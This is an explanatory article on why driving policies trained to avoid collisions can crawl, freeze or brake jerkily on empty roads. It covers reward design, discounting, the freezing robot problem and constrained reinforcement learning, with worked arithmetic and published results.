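# Over-conservative driving policies: why cars trained to avoid collisions may drive slowly or jerkily on empty roads

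## What counts as over-cautious driving?

A driving policy is the function, usually a neural network, that turns what an automated car observes into steering, throttle and brake commands many times a second. Engineers train these policies above all to avoid collisions, and some of them crawl along open roads, stop for no visible reason, or switch between hard throttle and hard braking when there are no obstacles nearby. Researchers call such policies over-conservative or over-cautious. The label needs a careful definition because slow driving is often correct.

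### How a car learns to drive

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator. At each time step, the policy receives the state of the scene and returns an action. According to *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a vehicle's state is often its position, velocity and heading, and its action is often an acceleration and steering angle. The simulator then moves the scene forward one step and issues a reward, a number that scores what just happened to the ego vehicle (the car that the policy controls). Designers choose how the reward is calculated. The reward in *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) encourages the car to complete its route and heavily penalises collisions and leaving the road. The negative reward for a crash is called the collision penalty. An episode is one complete drive, which ends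 when the car arrives, crashes or runs out of time.

Training aims to maximize the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards counting for less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) expresses this weighting with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. If γ is 0.99 and the policy acts ten times a second, a reward one second away keeps 90% of its value, one ten seconds away keeps 37%, and one for arriving a minute from now keeps about 0.24%.

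*BXRL* (2026) describes a training run on a simulated highway where collisions dominated the reward. In the first million time steps, the agent learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and keeping to the rightmost lane, and its survival score rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps, it kept right more often and its survival score had reached 0.85. It sped up only after that, so stopping the run earlier would have produced a slow driver. The faster agent crashed more, but the reward for the extra speed outweighed the added penalties.

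Imitation learning needs no reward. The method in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) is to record an expert driver and then fit a policy that predicts the expert's actions from the expert's observations. If the expert brakes when a truck ahead brakes, so will the policy. When the policy drives on its own, a small steering error takes the car a little closer to the kerb than the expert ever went. The recordings contain no example of steering back from there, so the next error is larger. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the term "covariate shift" for this mismatch between the situations in the recordings and those the policy encounters. Many recent systems train a policy by imitation first and then refine it with reinforcement learning.

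### The safety-performance frontier

Over-caution is caution that could be reduced to gain performance without adding risk. Applying this definition requires comparing policies on at least two scales, safety and performance. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every scale and strictly better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the safety-performance frontier. Choosing a slow policy on the frontier is a matter of preference, since it trades speed for safety. A slow policy inside the frontier wastes speed, because some other policy is just as safe and faster.

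The preference can arise without anyone deliberately choosing it. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) reports that the make-up of the training data strongly influenced how a policy balanced efficiency and safety, and that monotonous data led to a policy that favoured stopping.

*Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of a policy inside the frontier, meaning the car could make more progress without becoming less safe. The planner was trained only by imitation and tested on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a car's planned path through recorded traffic scenes, with higher scores being better. Reinforcement learning that gave positive credit only to paths that first passed safety checks raised the progress score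 from 80.9 to 85.9. The safety scores rose too, from 98.1 to 98.4 for avoiding collisions, from 94.7 to 98.0 for staying on the drivable area, and from 94.2 to 95.8 for time to collision (how long until an impact if nobody changes course). Comfort was unchanged.

A second pair of planners on the same benchmark is harder to judge. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier planner, AutoDrive-P³, as "overly conservative" because its training began with strict safety constraints. The paper's own training schedule rewards progress first and repairs safety afterwards. It raises the progress score from 83.7 to 88.9, but lowers the scores for collisions from 98.9 to 98.6, drivable area from 97.7 to 97.3 and time to collision from 96.6 to 95.5. The combined score rises from 90.2 to 91.8, but that reflects the weight the benchmark gives to progress.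 A different weighting could reverse the order, so the older planner's slowness looks like a preference for safety over progress.

A third planner in the same comparison, DriveWorld-VLA, complicates the verdict. It beats AutoDrive-P³ on collisions, drivable area, comfort and progress, and loses only on time to collision, by half a point. Whether AutoDrive-P³ gives up speed needlessly therefore depends on whether that half point reflects a real gain in safety. It may not, because a car can improve its time to collision just by driving more slowly. Zhang and colleagues set a minimum for progress in their training so that a policy could not raise the score "simply by slowing down".

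Policies also need to be compared on the same road and in the same traffic. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (Elayan and Kontar, 2026) applied the dominance rule to recordings of automated vehicles in Washington, D.C., and found that only 43 moments of driving, or 0.23%, lay on the frontier of safety, efficiency and interaction. The remaining 99.77% were not necessarily over-cautious, because a car with a pedestrian close by may be unable to score as well as one without. The paper's efficiency measure also leaves out travel time. It combines the gap to the vehicle in front with how well the car damps speed changes for the traffic behind.

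### Four drives

A car that passes a school at closing time at 30 km/h is not over-cautious. A child may step out from between parked cars, and because braking distance grows with the square of speed, the car needs about a third of the distance it would need at 50 km/h. A faster policy would be riskier. People may argue for 25 or 35 km/h instead, but that is a disagreement about preference.

The same 30 km/h is over-cautious on an empty, fully visible road with an 80 km/h limit. Each kilometre takes 120 seconds instead of 45, and nobody is there to benefit from the extra 75 seconds, so the policy lies inside the frontier.

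Slowing before a blind bend can be reasonable even if the bend turns out to be clear. A policy can act only on what the car observes, and a clear bend looks the same as one hiding a stopped truck until the sensors can detect what is around the corner. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human-Like Driving Policies in Collision Avoidance Tasks* (2020) includes such a pair, a stretch of road with an obstacle beyond the agent's field of view and a similar stretch without one. As long as the two look identical, no policy can take one fast and the other slowly. Slowing should therefore be judged across all the bends that look alike, and across that set it does reduce risk. It is over-cautious only when the car slows more than the risk of a hidden obstacle warrants.

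The last car averages exactly the right speed on the open road, but it does so by alternating throttle and brake. If performance means travel time alone, this driving is not a fault under the definition, which seems wrong. Suppose the car switches between accelerating and braking at 3 m/s² every half second. Its speed varies by only 1.5 m/s, but if each switch takes a tenth of a second, the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) is 60 m/s³. Elayan and Kontar count anything above 2.5 m/s³ as jerky. Performance therefore has to include smoothness, and a policy that holds a steady speed then dominates this one. The alternation may not be caused by caution, however. Control engineers call the use of only extreme commands bang-bang control, and it can arise for reasons unrelated to safety.

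### Why the empty road is the clean case

On a busy road, driving more slowly may make a car safer, and judging whether the added safety justifies the lost speed requires estimating the probability of rare crashes. An empty road has no collision risk to trade against speed, so a policy that stays in its lane is equally safe at any reasonable speed up to the limit. The best driving there is smooth and at the limit, and driving more slowly or jerkily has no safety benefit.

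An empty-road test, meaning a drive with no other road users or obstacles, can also show that a policy is not over-cautious. *Adaptive Behavior Generation for Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that the gap between a trained agent's average speed and its desired speed shrank on an empty highway, so traffic had been slowing the agent down.

Driving slowly on an empty road is not always over-cautious, because the policy may have no way to know the road is empty. Crests, hedges and parked vans hide areas from which something could emerge. Limited sensor range can also justify a lower speed, even on a straight road, since the car should be able to stop within the distance it can see. *Simulated Autonomous Driving in a Realistic Driving Environment using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an agent that learned to slow before narrow curves and intersections.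 The paper attributes most of the agent's remaining collisions to sensors that gave the necessary information too late for the chosen target speed, so the agent needed more caution.

A slippery surface matters even when the road is empty, because the car can slide off. On a flat curve with a radius of 100 metres, tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.8 can keep their grip up to about 100 km/h. With a coefficient of 0.2, a plausible value for packed snow, the limit is about 50 km/h.

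### Three symptoms

Some over-cautious policies drive slowly, some stop and stay stopped, and some oscillate. Average speed alone cannot distinguish these failures. A car that drives steadily at 40 km/h has the same average speed as one that spends half its time at 80 km/h and half standing still, and an oscillating car may average exactly the desired speed. The share of time spent nearly stationary identifies the car that stops, and jerk identifies the one that oscillates.

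Stopping is the symptom that people most easily mistake for safety. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) collects incidents in which stopped automated vehicles blocked traffic lanes and got in the way of emergency services. A car stopped in a traffic lane is an obstacle and may well be less safe than a moving one.

### The freezing robot problem

The freezing robot problem is an older robotics term for this kind of over-caution. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes how, once the surroundings pass a certain level of complexity, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. The usual setting is a dense crowd. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) mentions shopping malls, canteens, train stations and airport terminals.

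The mechanism is mostly geometric. A planner marks out the area that each pedestrian might occupy over the next few seconds, and the less certain the prediction, the larger the area. In a crowd, these areas merge and block the way. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which people are standing still. If the robot must keep a distance Ω from everyone, and the people in front of it stand less than 2Ω apart and no more than Ω away, it has no permissible forward velocity. It then halts or oscillates indefinitely, so the same cause can produce two of the symptoms.

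Better prediction alone does not solve the problem. People in a crowd make room for someone who walks towards them, and a planner that does not account for this will find no gap even with a perfect forecast of where everyone is going. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, point out that if a vehicle always yields, pedestrians learn to step in front of it every time, until it makes no progress. Their trial, with 27 volunteers and a real vehicle limited to 0.2 m/s, included three emergency stops. The volunteers involved said they had been testing the human operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without one.

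The benefits of freezing also do not reliably outweigh its drawbacks. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) simulated a robot among up to 21 pedestrians in an arena three metres square. At the highest density, their learned policy reached its goal without a collision in 86.4% of episodes and spent under 1% of its time frozen. ORCA, a standard geometric planner, froze more often and succeeded in 74.8% of episodes, even though it had access to everyone's true position and velocity. Both collisions and timeouts count as failures, so these figures do not show which method hit fewer people.

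Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, argue that the traditional picture of freezing is too narrow because it also occurs at low density, as hesitation, such as when an automated car creeps across an intersection. They cite earlier experiments in which performance became three times worse at 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, while literal freezing began only at 0.55. They think the robot misjudges how willing people are to make room, especially when it treats that willingness as fixed. Their example is a robot that needlessly gives way to a pedestrian at a door wide enough for both. They call this single case anecdotal, so the explanation is plausible but not established. Evidence from road traffic supports the wider point that freezing can happen without a crowd. Zhang, Guang and colleagues (2024), in *Scene Modeling of Autonomous Vehicles Avoiding Stationary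 and Moving Vehicles*, describe cars on narrow roads that oscillate in place or stop awkwardly when another vehicle approaches.

These accounts all depend on other road users, so they cannot explain why a car stops on an empty road, and modelling human cooperation will not get it moving again. Several possible explanations do not involve other road users. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) identified an "inertia problem" in policies trained by imitation. In recorded driving, a car that is stationary at one moment is nearly always stationary at the next, so the policy learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In reinforcement learning, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) warns that simulated cars can learn to freeze unless they receive enough positive reward alongside the penalties, especially early in training. *The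 Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a robot whose internal scoring rates waiting one more instant as slightly better than committing to either of two similar routes. The calculation gives the same result at the next instant, so the robot stays where it is.

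## Why can a collision penalty teach a car to crawl or to stay parked?

The reward function adds the collision penalty to the car's other rewards and penalties, so its effect depends on how large it is relative to them. A parked car never incurs the collision penalty, so a policy that loses more reward through crashes than it gains by covering distance can raise its return by driving less. Sometimes the highest return it can achieve comes from not driving at all.

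### The parked-car arithmetic

Take a 10 km trip that pays 10 points per kilometre, so a car that arrives earns 100. A car that crashes halfway has earned 50 points by then and loses a penalty C, which leaves 50 − C. A parked car earns 0. If the car crashes on a fraction q of its trips, always at the halfway point, the average trip is worth

(1 − q) × 100 + q × (50 − C) = 100 − q × (50 + C).

Parking is better when the average trip has a negative value, which happens when the crash probability q exceeds 100/(50 + C). With a collision penalty of C = 1,000, the threshold is 9.5%. A policy early in training may crash on 20% of its trips. Its average trip is then worth −110 points, so parking is the better choice.

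A penalty of 1,000 is still lenient by the standards of real traffic. A policy at the threshold completes 9.5 trips, or 95 km, for every crash, and drives another 5 km on the trip that fails. That makes one crash per 100 km, and any policy that crashes slightly less often earns more by driving than by parking. With C = 10,000, the threshold falls to about 1% of trips, or one crash per 1,000 km. The break-even distance in this example is C/10 kilometres, because the car earns 10 points per kilometre and needs C points to offset each crash.

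For comparison, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* cites human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. A penalty of 248,000 would be needed to require the San Francisco rate, and a policy should then park unless it crashes on fewer than one trip in about 2,480. For the beginner that crashes on 20% of its trips, driving is worthwhile only if the penalty is below 450, so no single value of C can both require the San Francisco rate and make driving worthwhile for the beginner.

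Parking is only a local optimum. It earns more than any similar policy, but a very different policy that drove well would earn nearly 100 points. Reinforcement learning improves a policy through many small changes and keeps those that raise the return. A parked car that starts to move will at first steer badly and crash, which lowers its return. If it goes back to parking, it also stops collecting the experience it could learn to steer from.

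*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* explains how this happens in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. PPO trains a value function, a network that predicts the return from each situation. PPO then makes an action more likely if the outcome was better than predicted and less likely if it was worse. A car driving at random hits a road edge far more often than it reaches the goal, so most of the early signals are negative. PPO makes the actions that led to them, such as accelerating hard, less likely, and the car can end up stationary.

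The paper's agents avoided this. They earned 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 0.75 for each collision or contact with a road edge, and could keep driving afterwards. A car that touched one kerb and still arrived therefore earned 0.25, more than a parked car. After training, 99.8% of agents reached their goals in unseen test scenes. But they crashed about once every 30 minutes, far more often than people do, so their success does not show that a penalty strict enough for real roads would have worked from the start.

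The same arithmetic can favor crawling when the car can choose its speed. Suppose the beginner's crash risk grows with the square of speed, from 1.25% of trips at 12.5 km/h to 5% at 25 km/h and 20% at 50 km/h. With C = 1,000, the average trip is worth 87 points at 12.5 km/h, 47.5 at 25 km/h and −110 at 50 km/h. The slowest speed scores highest because the reward for a trip is the same however long it takes.

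As the policy gets safer, the difference shrinks, but driving slowly still scores higher. If the policy becomes a hundred times safer at every speed, the trip is worth 99.9 points at 12.5 km/h and 97.9 at 50 km/h. The *BXRL* agent in the previous section sped up once it had learned to avoid crashes, but it was also rewarded for speed.

### An audit of published penalties

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely, mostly with help from the original researchers. Nine of the ten reward functions could be used to compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Almost anyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine functions gave the crash a higher score. In the worked example, this corresponds to a collision penalty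 below 50.

Knox and colleagues then calculated each reward function's indifference point, the distance a car would have to drive per crash for driving to score the same as parking. They compared these distances with rough estimates for human drivers. Their lowest benchmark was a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, whose crash rate they estimated by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. Under even the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as this driver would still score at least as well by driving as by parking. One of the nine came from a racing game, and they note that real-world standards should not apply to it.

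Cars can learn to park even though published penalties are small, because a penalty that is too small for a fully trained car can still be too large for one early in training, as C = 1,000 is in the example. The way researchers choose penalties may also have kept them small. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove satisfactorily. A team that tried a large penalty and got a parked car would probably have reduced it. The audit did not test this explanation.

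Knox and colleagues consider the objection that a realistic collision penalty would stop the car from learning. While the policy is still too unsafe to drive, staying parked could score better than driving, and training could get stuck "in a conservative local optimum of not moving". They reply that designers could start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it gradually as the policy improves, until it reflects acceptable risk on a real road.

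The worked example shows how closely such a schedule would have to follow the policy's progress.

| Trips that end in a crash | Penalty at which driving and parking break even | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 450 | 45 km |
| 5% | 1,950 | 195 km |
| 1% | 9,950 | 995 km |
| 0.1% | 99,950 | 9,995 km |

If the designers raised the penalty to 9,950 while the car still crashed on 5% of its trips, parking would become the better choice again. Raising the penalty on a fixed timetable is therefore risky, and it should rise only after the measured crash rate has fallen. The crash rate also becomes harder to measure as it falls. At a rate of 0.1%, about 90% of 100-trip batches contain no crash, and most of the rest contain a single crash, which brings a penalty of nearly 100,000 points. The policy would therefore learn from long stretches with no penalty and an occasional enormous one.

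Knox and colleagues propose the gradual increase but report no experiment with it. Constrained reinforcement learning makes a related adjustment automatically by changing the weight on collisions during training.

### Paying by the time step

Some designers also reward safety directly, with a small bonus for every time step without a collision, so a car earns more bonus points by taking longer to arrive. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 points per step, a step lasts 0.1 seconds, and the destination is 500 m away. At 10 m/s, the drive takes 500 steps and earns 50 points. At 5 m/s, it takes 1,000 steps and earns 100. If the episode has a time limit of 200 seconds, a car that never arrives earns 200.

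Discounting moves this effect towards the end of the route. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an endless stream of bonuses is worth only 10 points now. From 500 m away, driving at 10 m/s is worth 9.93 points and driving at 5 m/s is worth just under 10, so slowing down gains little. From 50 m away, driving at 10 m/s is worth 3.9 points, driving at 5 m/s is worth 6.3, and stopping for good is worth 10. The car could therefore drive normally for most of the route and then slow down or stop just before the destination. A reward for arriving removes the incentive to stop if it exceeds 10 points.

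A reward term meant to encourage good driving can also reward waiting. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found an example in Roach, an earlier planner trained in the CARLA simulator. At every step, Roach gets a reward for matching a target speed. The target at a red light is zero, so a stopped car gets the full speed reward with no risk of crashing. Lights in CARLA stay red for long periods and green for short ones, and the policy sometimes learned to wait at a green light for the next red.

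In many training runs, the policy eventually stopped doing this, but traces of the behaviour remained. One fully trained policy slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light, then accelerated to 5 m/s after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that it slowed to catch the next red light. This explanation fits the reward, but they did not test it.

Other common reward terms have the same weakness. A car parked in the middle of its lane and aligned with it scores well for position and heading at every step, and it incurs no penalty for abrupt commands. The larger these terms are compared with the reward for moving, the more training favors parking.

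A survival bonus does less harm if every episode has the same length. Jaeger and colleagues used one in nuPlan, a simulator whose scenes always last 15 seconds. Without the bonus, the planners drove aggressively, because a car that finished its route early had nothing left to earn and so no reason to avoid a crash. They assigned 60 of the 100 available points to survival, spread evenly over the 15 seconds. Driving slowly could not prolong the scene, so it could not earn extra survival points. The resulting planner still had a higher progress score than the rule-based and imitation-trained planners in the comparison. But a parked car would also have collected the 60 points, so only the other 40 gave the policy a reason to move.

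### Discounting a crash

Discounting reduces the penalty for a crash more the later it happens, so a car can lower its penalty by driving slowly. With a crash penalty of 1,000 points and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a car that drives at 10 m/s and hits an obstacle 100 m ahead after 100 steps receives a discounted penalty of 366 points. At 5 m/s, it takes 200 steps to reach the obstacle and the penalty is 134 points, which is 232 fewer.

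Slowing down loses the car very little progress reward. In the worked example, it earns 0.01 points per metre, so the discounted progress reward over those 100 metres is 0.63 points at 10 m/s and 0.43 at 5 m/s. Driving at the lower speed therefore loses 0.2 points of progress reward but reduces the discounted collision penalty by 232 points, even though the car still hits the obstacle. In a real drive, slowing down also leaves more time to brake or steer, so it is hard to tell from a trained policy's behaviour how much of its caution comes from discounting.

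Discounting also makes late progress worth less, which encourages speed. With no risk of a crash, a car driving steadily at 10 m/s can expect discounted progress worth 1 point, and a car at 5 m/s half a point. Jaeger and colleagues rely on this effect and include no separate reward for arriving sooner.

Which effect is stronger depends on whether driving gains or loses points on average. Suppose the chance of a crash per metre is the same at every speed. If the expected penalty per metre is larger than the reward per metre, the best policy is to stand still, because that postpones the losses. If the reward is larger, the best policy is to drive as fast as possible. Discounting does not change the break-even point, but it makes the best policy switch from full speed to standing still when the expected penalty rises even slightly above the reward. Since crash risk per metre usually rises with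 speed, a real policy may settle on a speed in between.

### When slowness costs nothing

Some reward functions include no term for speed or progress. Jaeger and colleagues discuss one that Lu and colleagues used in 2023, which penalized only collisions and leaving the road. In traffic that reacts to the car, standing still would have been optimal under this reward. Lu and colleagues' policy learned to drive because they also trained it to imitate human drivers, and because they trained it in replayed traffic, where the other cars follow their recorded paths and hit anything stopped in the way.

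In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) report a milder version on a simulated four-lane highway. They first rewarded the car for every second it was moving, at any speed. The policy learned to avoid collisions but became "too conservative". It could earn as much at a crawl as at full speed, and crawling made the drive less likely to end early.

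The problem here is more that the car gained nothing by going faster than that it gained by prolonging its trip. Episodes lasted about 40 seconds, so a slower car could not collect more rewards than a faster one that also avoided crashing. Srinivasan and colleagues replaced the bonus with a reward for accelerating or holding a high speed, and report that this removed the problem. They first set this reward too high, and the car only accelerated until it crashed. They settled on 0.5 points, with a collision penalty of 1. They give no speeds or crash rates for the different versions, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

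Two steps at high speed could make up for the stated collision penalty, but a crash also ended the drive, so the car lost any reward it could still have earned. For a car that crashed early, that loss could be far larger than the penalty.

A reward that includes a speed term still leads to very slow driving or an immobile car if the term's weight is too small, according to *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos, 2019). The reward in that paper subtracts 20 points for a collision and 0.5 times the square of the gap between actual and desired speed.

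If the desired speed is 20 m/s, for example, a stopped car loses 200 points per step under these weights, ten times the penalty for a collision. If the speed weight were a thousand times smaller, the car would lose 0.2 points per step and could stay parked for 100 steps before losing as much as it would in one collision. Because the speed term squares the gap between actual and desired speed, it discourages parking much more strongly than driving slightly too slowly. At 19 m/s, the car loses only half a point per step under the original weights.

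### What remains on an empty road

A bonus per time step rewards the car for prolonging the drive, with or without traffic. On an empty road, nothing offsets that incentive unless the reward also includes progress or arrival. The habit of waiting at green lights can also occur without other vehicles.

If the reward omits speed, a car on an empty road receives the same reward for driving slowly as for driving fast. A policy that learned to crawl in traffic may therefore keep crawling when the traffic is gone.

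Discounting should make the car drive faster on an empty road, provided the car is rewarded for progress and the value function predicts no crash. But that prediction is only an estimate. If training included few empty roads, the value function may predict danger where there is none, and discounting will then favour delay.

A collision penalty can teach a car to stay parked even when there is no traffic, because an untrained car can still hit a kerb or a wall. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained a single simulated car among fixed obstacles. At every step the car received a reward equal to its current speed, and it lost 100 points for each collision. The task still had a minimum speed above zero, partly because "standing still is an excellent method for avoiding collisions".

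A minimum speed prevents parking, but the incentive to avoid driving remains, so the car can still settle at the minimum. The rule would also be dangerous on a public road, because cars have to stop for red lights and pedestrians.

### Paying for the route

Jaeger and colleagues changed what the car earns. The only source of reward in CaRL is route completion, the share of the planned route that the car drives. At each step, the reward is

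r = RC × p − T.

RC is the percentage of the route covered during that step, so a complete route yields at most 100 points. The factor p lies between 0 and 1 and falls when the car commits minor faults. For example, it drops from 1 to 0 as the car's speed rises from the limit to 8 km/h above it. Major infractions, such as colliding or running a red light, end the episode. T is an extra penalty applied when that happens, and it is 1 point for collisions and red lights and 0 for everything else.

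If a reward adds points for comfort, a parked car can earn them by staying still. CaRL instead multiplies route progress by comfort, so a parked car, which covers 0% of the route, cannot earn a positive reward. The episode also ends if the car barely moves for more than 90 seconds, so it cannot wait indefinitely for an easier moment to start.

In the parked-car comparison, a crash halfway along the route earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, and parking earns 0. CaRL's reward would fail Knox and colleagues' test because it scores a guaranteed crash above staying parked. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately keep the penalty T small so that a car early in training does not lose points for starting to drive.

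The policy still has a reason to be careful, because a crash forfeits the rest of the route. With discounting, the loss depends mainly on the points the car would have earned over the next few seconds. CaRL trained at ten steps per second with a discount factor of 0.99. On a 1 km route, a car at 10 m/s earns 0.1 points per step, so its future progress is worth about 10 points and it loses about 11 by crashing. At 1 m/s, it loses about 2. A fixed penalty of 1,000 would be the same at both speeds. Under CaRL's reward, the loss from a crash shrinks along with the benefit of driving, so it cannot easily make parking the better option.

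The drawback is that the reward gives an untrained policy little guidance on how to drive. Jaeger and colleagues tested whether larger mini-batches, the sets of recorded steps that the algorithm averages over before each update of the network, could compensate. They trained policies with both rewards and measured the driving score, which combines route completion with deductions for infractions, up to a maximum of 100. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

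| Reward | Score with mini-batches of 256 | Score with mini-batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

Roach's detailed reward worked better with small batches. With large ones, its policy got stuck without driving on many routes, scoring well for position and heading but poorly for speed. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that larger batches smooth out the random variation that would otherwise help a policy escape a local optimum. The scores are strong evidence that the choice of reward can decide whether a car drives or stays put, since both rewards were used with the same batch size.

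Larger batches also made it practical to train on more data. When Jaeger and colleagues went from 10 million steps with mini-batches of 1,024 to 300 million steps with mini-batches of 16,384, the driving score rose from 31 to 64 and route completion rose from 63% to 82%. They increased the data and the batch size together, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

CaRL's final policy averaged 16.4 km/h on the test routes, compared with 12.5 km/h for PDM-Lite, a planner with hand-written rules. PDM-Lite had half as many collisions with vehicles and a higher driving score, 73 compared with 64. But PDM-Lite also receives information about upcoming hazards that CaRL does not have, so the comparison does not show that PDM-Lite needs to drive slowly to be safe.

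Adding rewards for things other than progress can bring back the incentive to park. For a second nuPlan version, Jaeger and colleagues added separate rewards for time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, to match how nuPlan scores a drive. Progress made up only 5/16 of the reward, so a stationary car could earn the other 11/16. The planner still drove well in nuPlan, where each scene begins with the car already moving at the human driver's speed. In preliminary experiments in CARLA, the same kind of reward made driving worse, which Jaeger and colleagues attribute to the local optimum of not driving. Starting the car in motion may hide a flaw in the reward that appears when the car has to set off by itself.

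### Other remedies and current practice

Ending the episode at a collision, without any penalty, is similar to CaRL's approach. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* describes a version in which the simulator removes a car when it crashes. An untrained policy then receives almost no signal until it reaches the goal by accident, after which training reinforces the actions that led there. The value function cannot become too pessimistic because there are no negative rewards. This method depends on accidental success being reasonably likely. It works on the paper's small maps, where each trip lasts at most nine seconds, but an untrained policy would almost never complete a 10 km trip by chance. CaRL avoids this problem by rewarding every metre of progress.

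If the reward must keep explicit penalties, the same paper recommends enough exploration early in training. PPO can include a bonus for varied behaviour, so that the car keeps using the throttle after its first crashes and has a chance to find the goal.

A penalty for every time step discourages slow driving, but it can also make crashing score better than finishing the trip. At 10 m/s, the 10 km trip in the worked example takes 10,000 steps of 0.1 seconds. A time penalty of 0.1 points per step adds up to 1,000 points, as much as the smaller of the two collision penalties in that example, which is already enough to make the beginner park. Without discounting, a policy that cannot drive faster than 5 m/s would lose at least 2,000 points by completing the trip but only 1,000 by crashing at the start. The time penalty has to be large enough to discourage crawling but small enough that the policy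 never gains by crashing to avoid it.

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys about 100 papers that used CARLA. Collision penalties, speed control and deviation from the centre of the lane were among the most common reward terms. The review also lists bonuses for each collision-free time step, penalties for elapsed time, and rewards for progress or fast completion. Researchers therefore still use both the incentives that slow a car down and the usual remedies.

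Speed terms are popular, but a car can still learn to crawl or stay parked if its speed term is too small relative to the other terms in the reward. Checking this for a published policy requires the full reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one described all four thoroughly.

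## Why do constraints and safety filters add more caution than intended?

A fixed collision penalty that suits a well-trained driving policy can be far too large for one early in training. Two common methods avoid the need to choose a fixed penalty. Constrained reinforcement learning maximises reward while keeping an expected cost, such as the collision rate, below a set limit, and it adjusts the penalty during training. A safety filter is a separate check that replaces or corrects any command from the policy that it classifies as unsafe. Either method can slow a car more than its designers intended, because the adjusted penalty can rise much faster than it falls, and filters often combine several pessimistic assumptions.

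### A limit in place of a penalty

Constrained training keeps two scores. The reward counts progress, comfort and the like, and the cost counts harm, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. If J_r is the expected reward of a drive and J_c its expected cost, the problem is

maximise J_r subject to J_c ≤ d.

If each collision counts as 1, a limit of d = 0.01 allows one crash per hundred drives. The designers choose d, so they don't have to decide how many points to deduct for a crash.

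The usual method combines both scores in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L = J_r − λ × (J_c − d).

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the number of points that training deducts for each unit of cost, so it works as a collision penalty that can change. Training alternates between two steps. It first holds λ fixed and improves the policy, as ordinary reinforcement learning would with that penalty. It then measures the cost and corrects the multiplier:

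λ ← λ + α × (J_c − d), but never below 0.

The step size α sets how fast λ changes. λ rises when the car crashes more often than the limit allows and falls when it crashes less often, which gives progress more weight again. Ideally, λ settles at the smallest value that keeps the crash rate within the limit.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

Suppose the limit d is 0.01 and an early policy crashes on 21% of its drives. Each update then adds 0.20 times the step size to λ. Once the crashes stop, each update subtracts only 0.01 times the step size, because the cost cannot fall below 0. Undoing one of the early updates therefore takes 20 later ones. With a stricter limit of 0.001, it takes 209.

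The slow descent does harm mainly because λ tends to rise past the right value first. Each update changes the network only slightly, and the cost estimate partly reflects how the car drove some time ago, so λ keeps growing while the car is still adapting to earlier increases.

The 10 km trip from the previous section is worth 100 points. With a step size of 100 and a crash rate of 21%, the crash penalty λ rises by 20 points per update and reaches 1,000 after 50 updates. If the car then parks and stops crashing, λ falls by 1 point per update. Driving with a 21% crash rate scores the same as parking when λ is about 426, so parking scores better until λ has fallen for 574 updates. If the car then sets off with its old skills, it crashes and λ rises again. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* that these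 alternating updates can oscillate, particularly when the learning rates are badly chosen.

The settings of an older method, SafeDQN, barely let the multiplier λ fall. *How to Learn from Risk* (Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues, 2022) started λ at 100, with a limit of 0.001 and a step size of 1, and updated it about 1,000 times per run (every 2,000 steps for 2 million steps). Even if the car never crashed, λ could only fall to about 99. Crashes could raise λ, but for a car that drove too timidly it was in effect a fixed penalty.

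A limit that the car cannot reach has a similar effect, because λ then never falls during training. Engineers can reduce the overshoot by adding a term proportional to the current violation, which disappears when the violation does. This makes λ respond faster but does not help with an unreachable limit.

### One weight for every road

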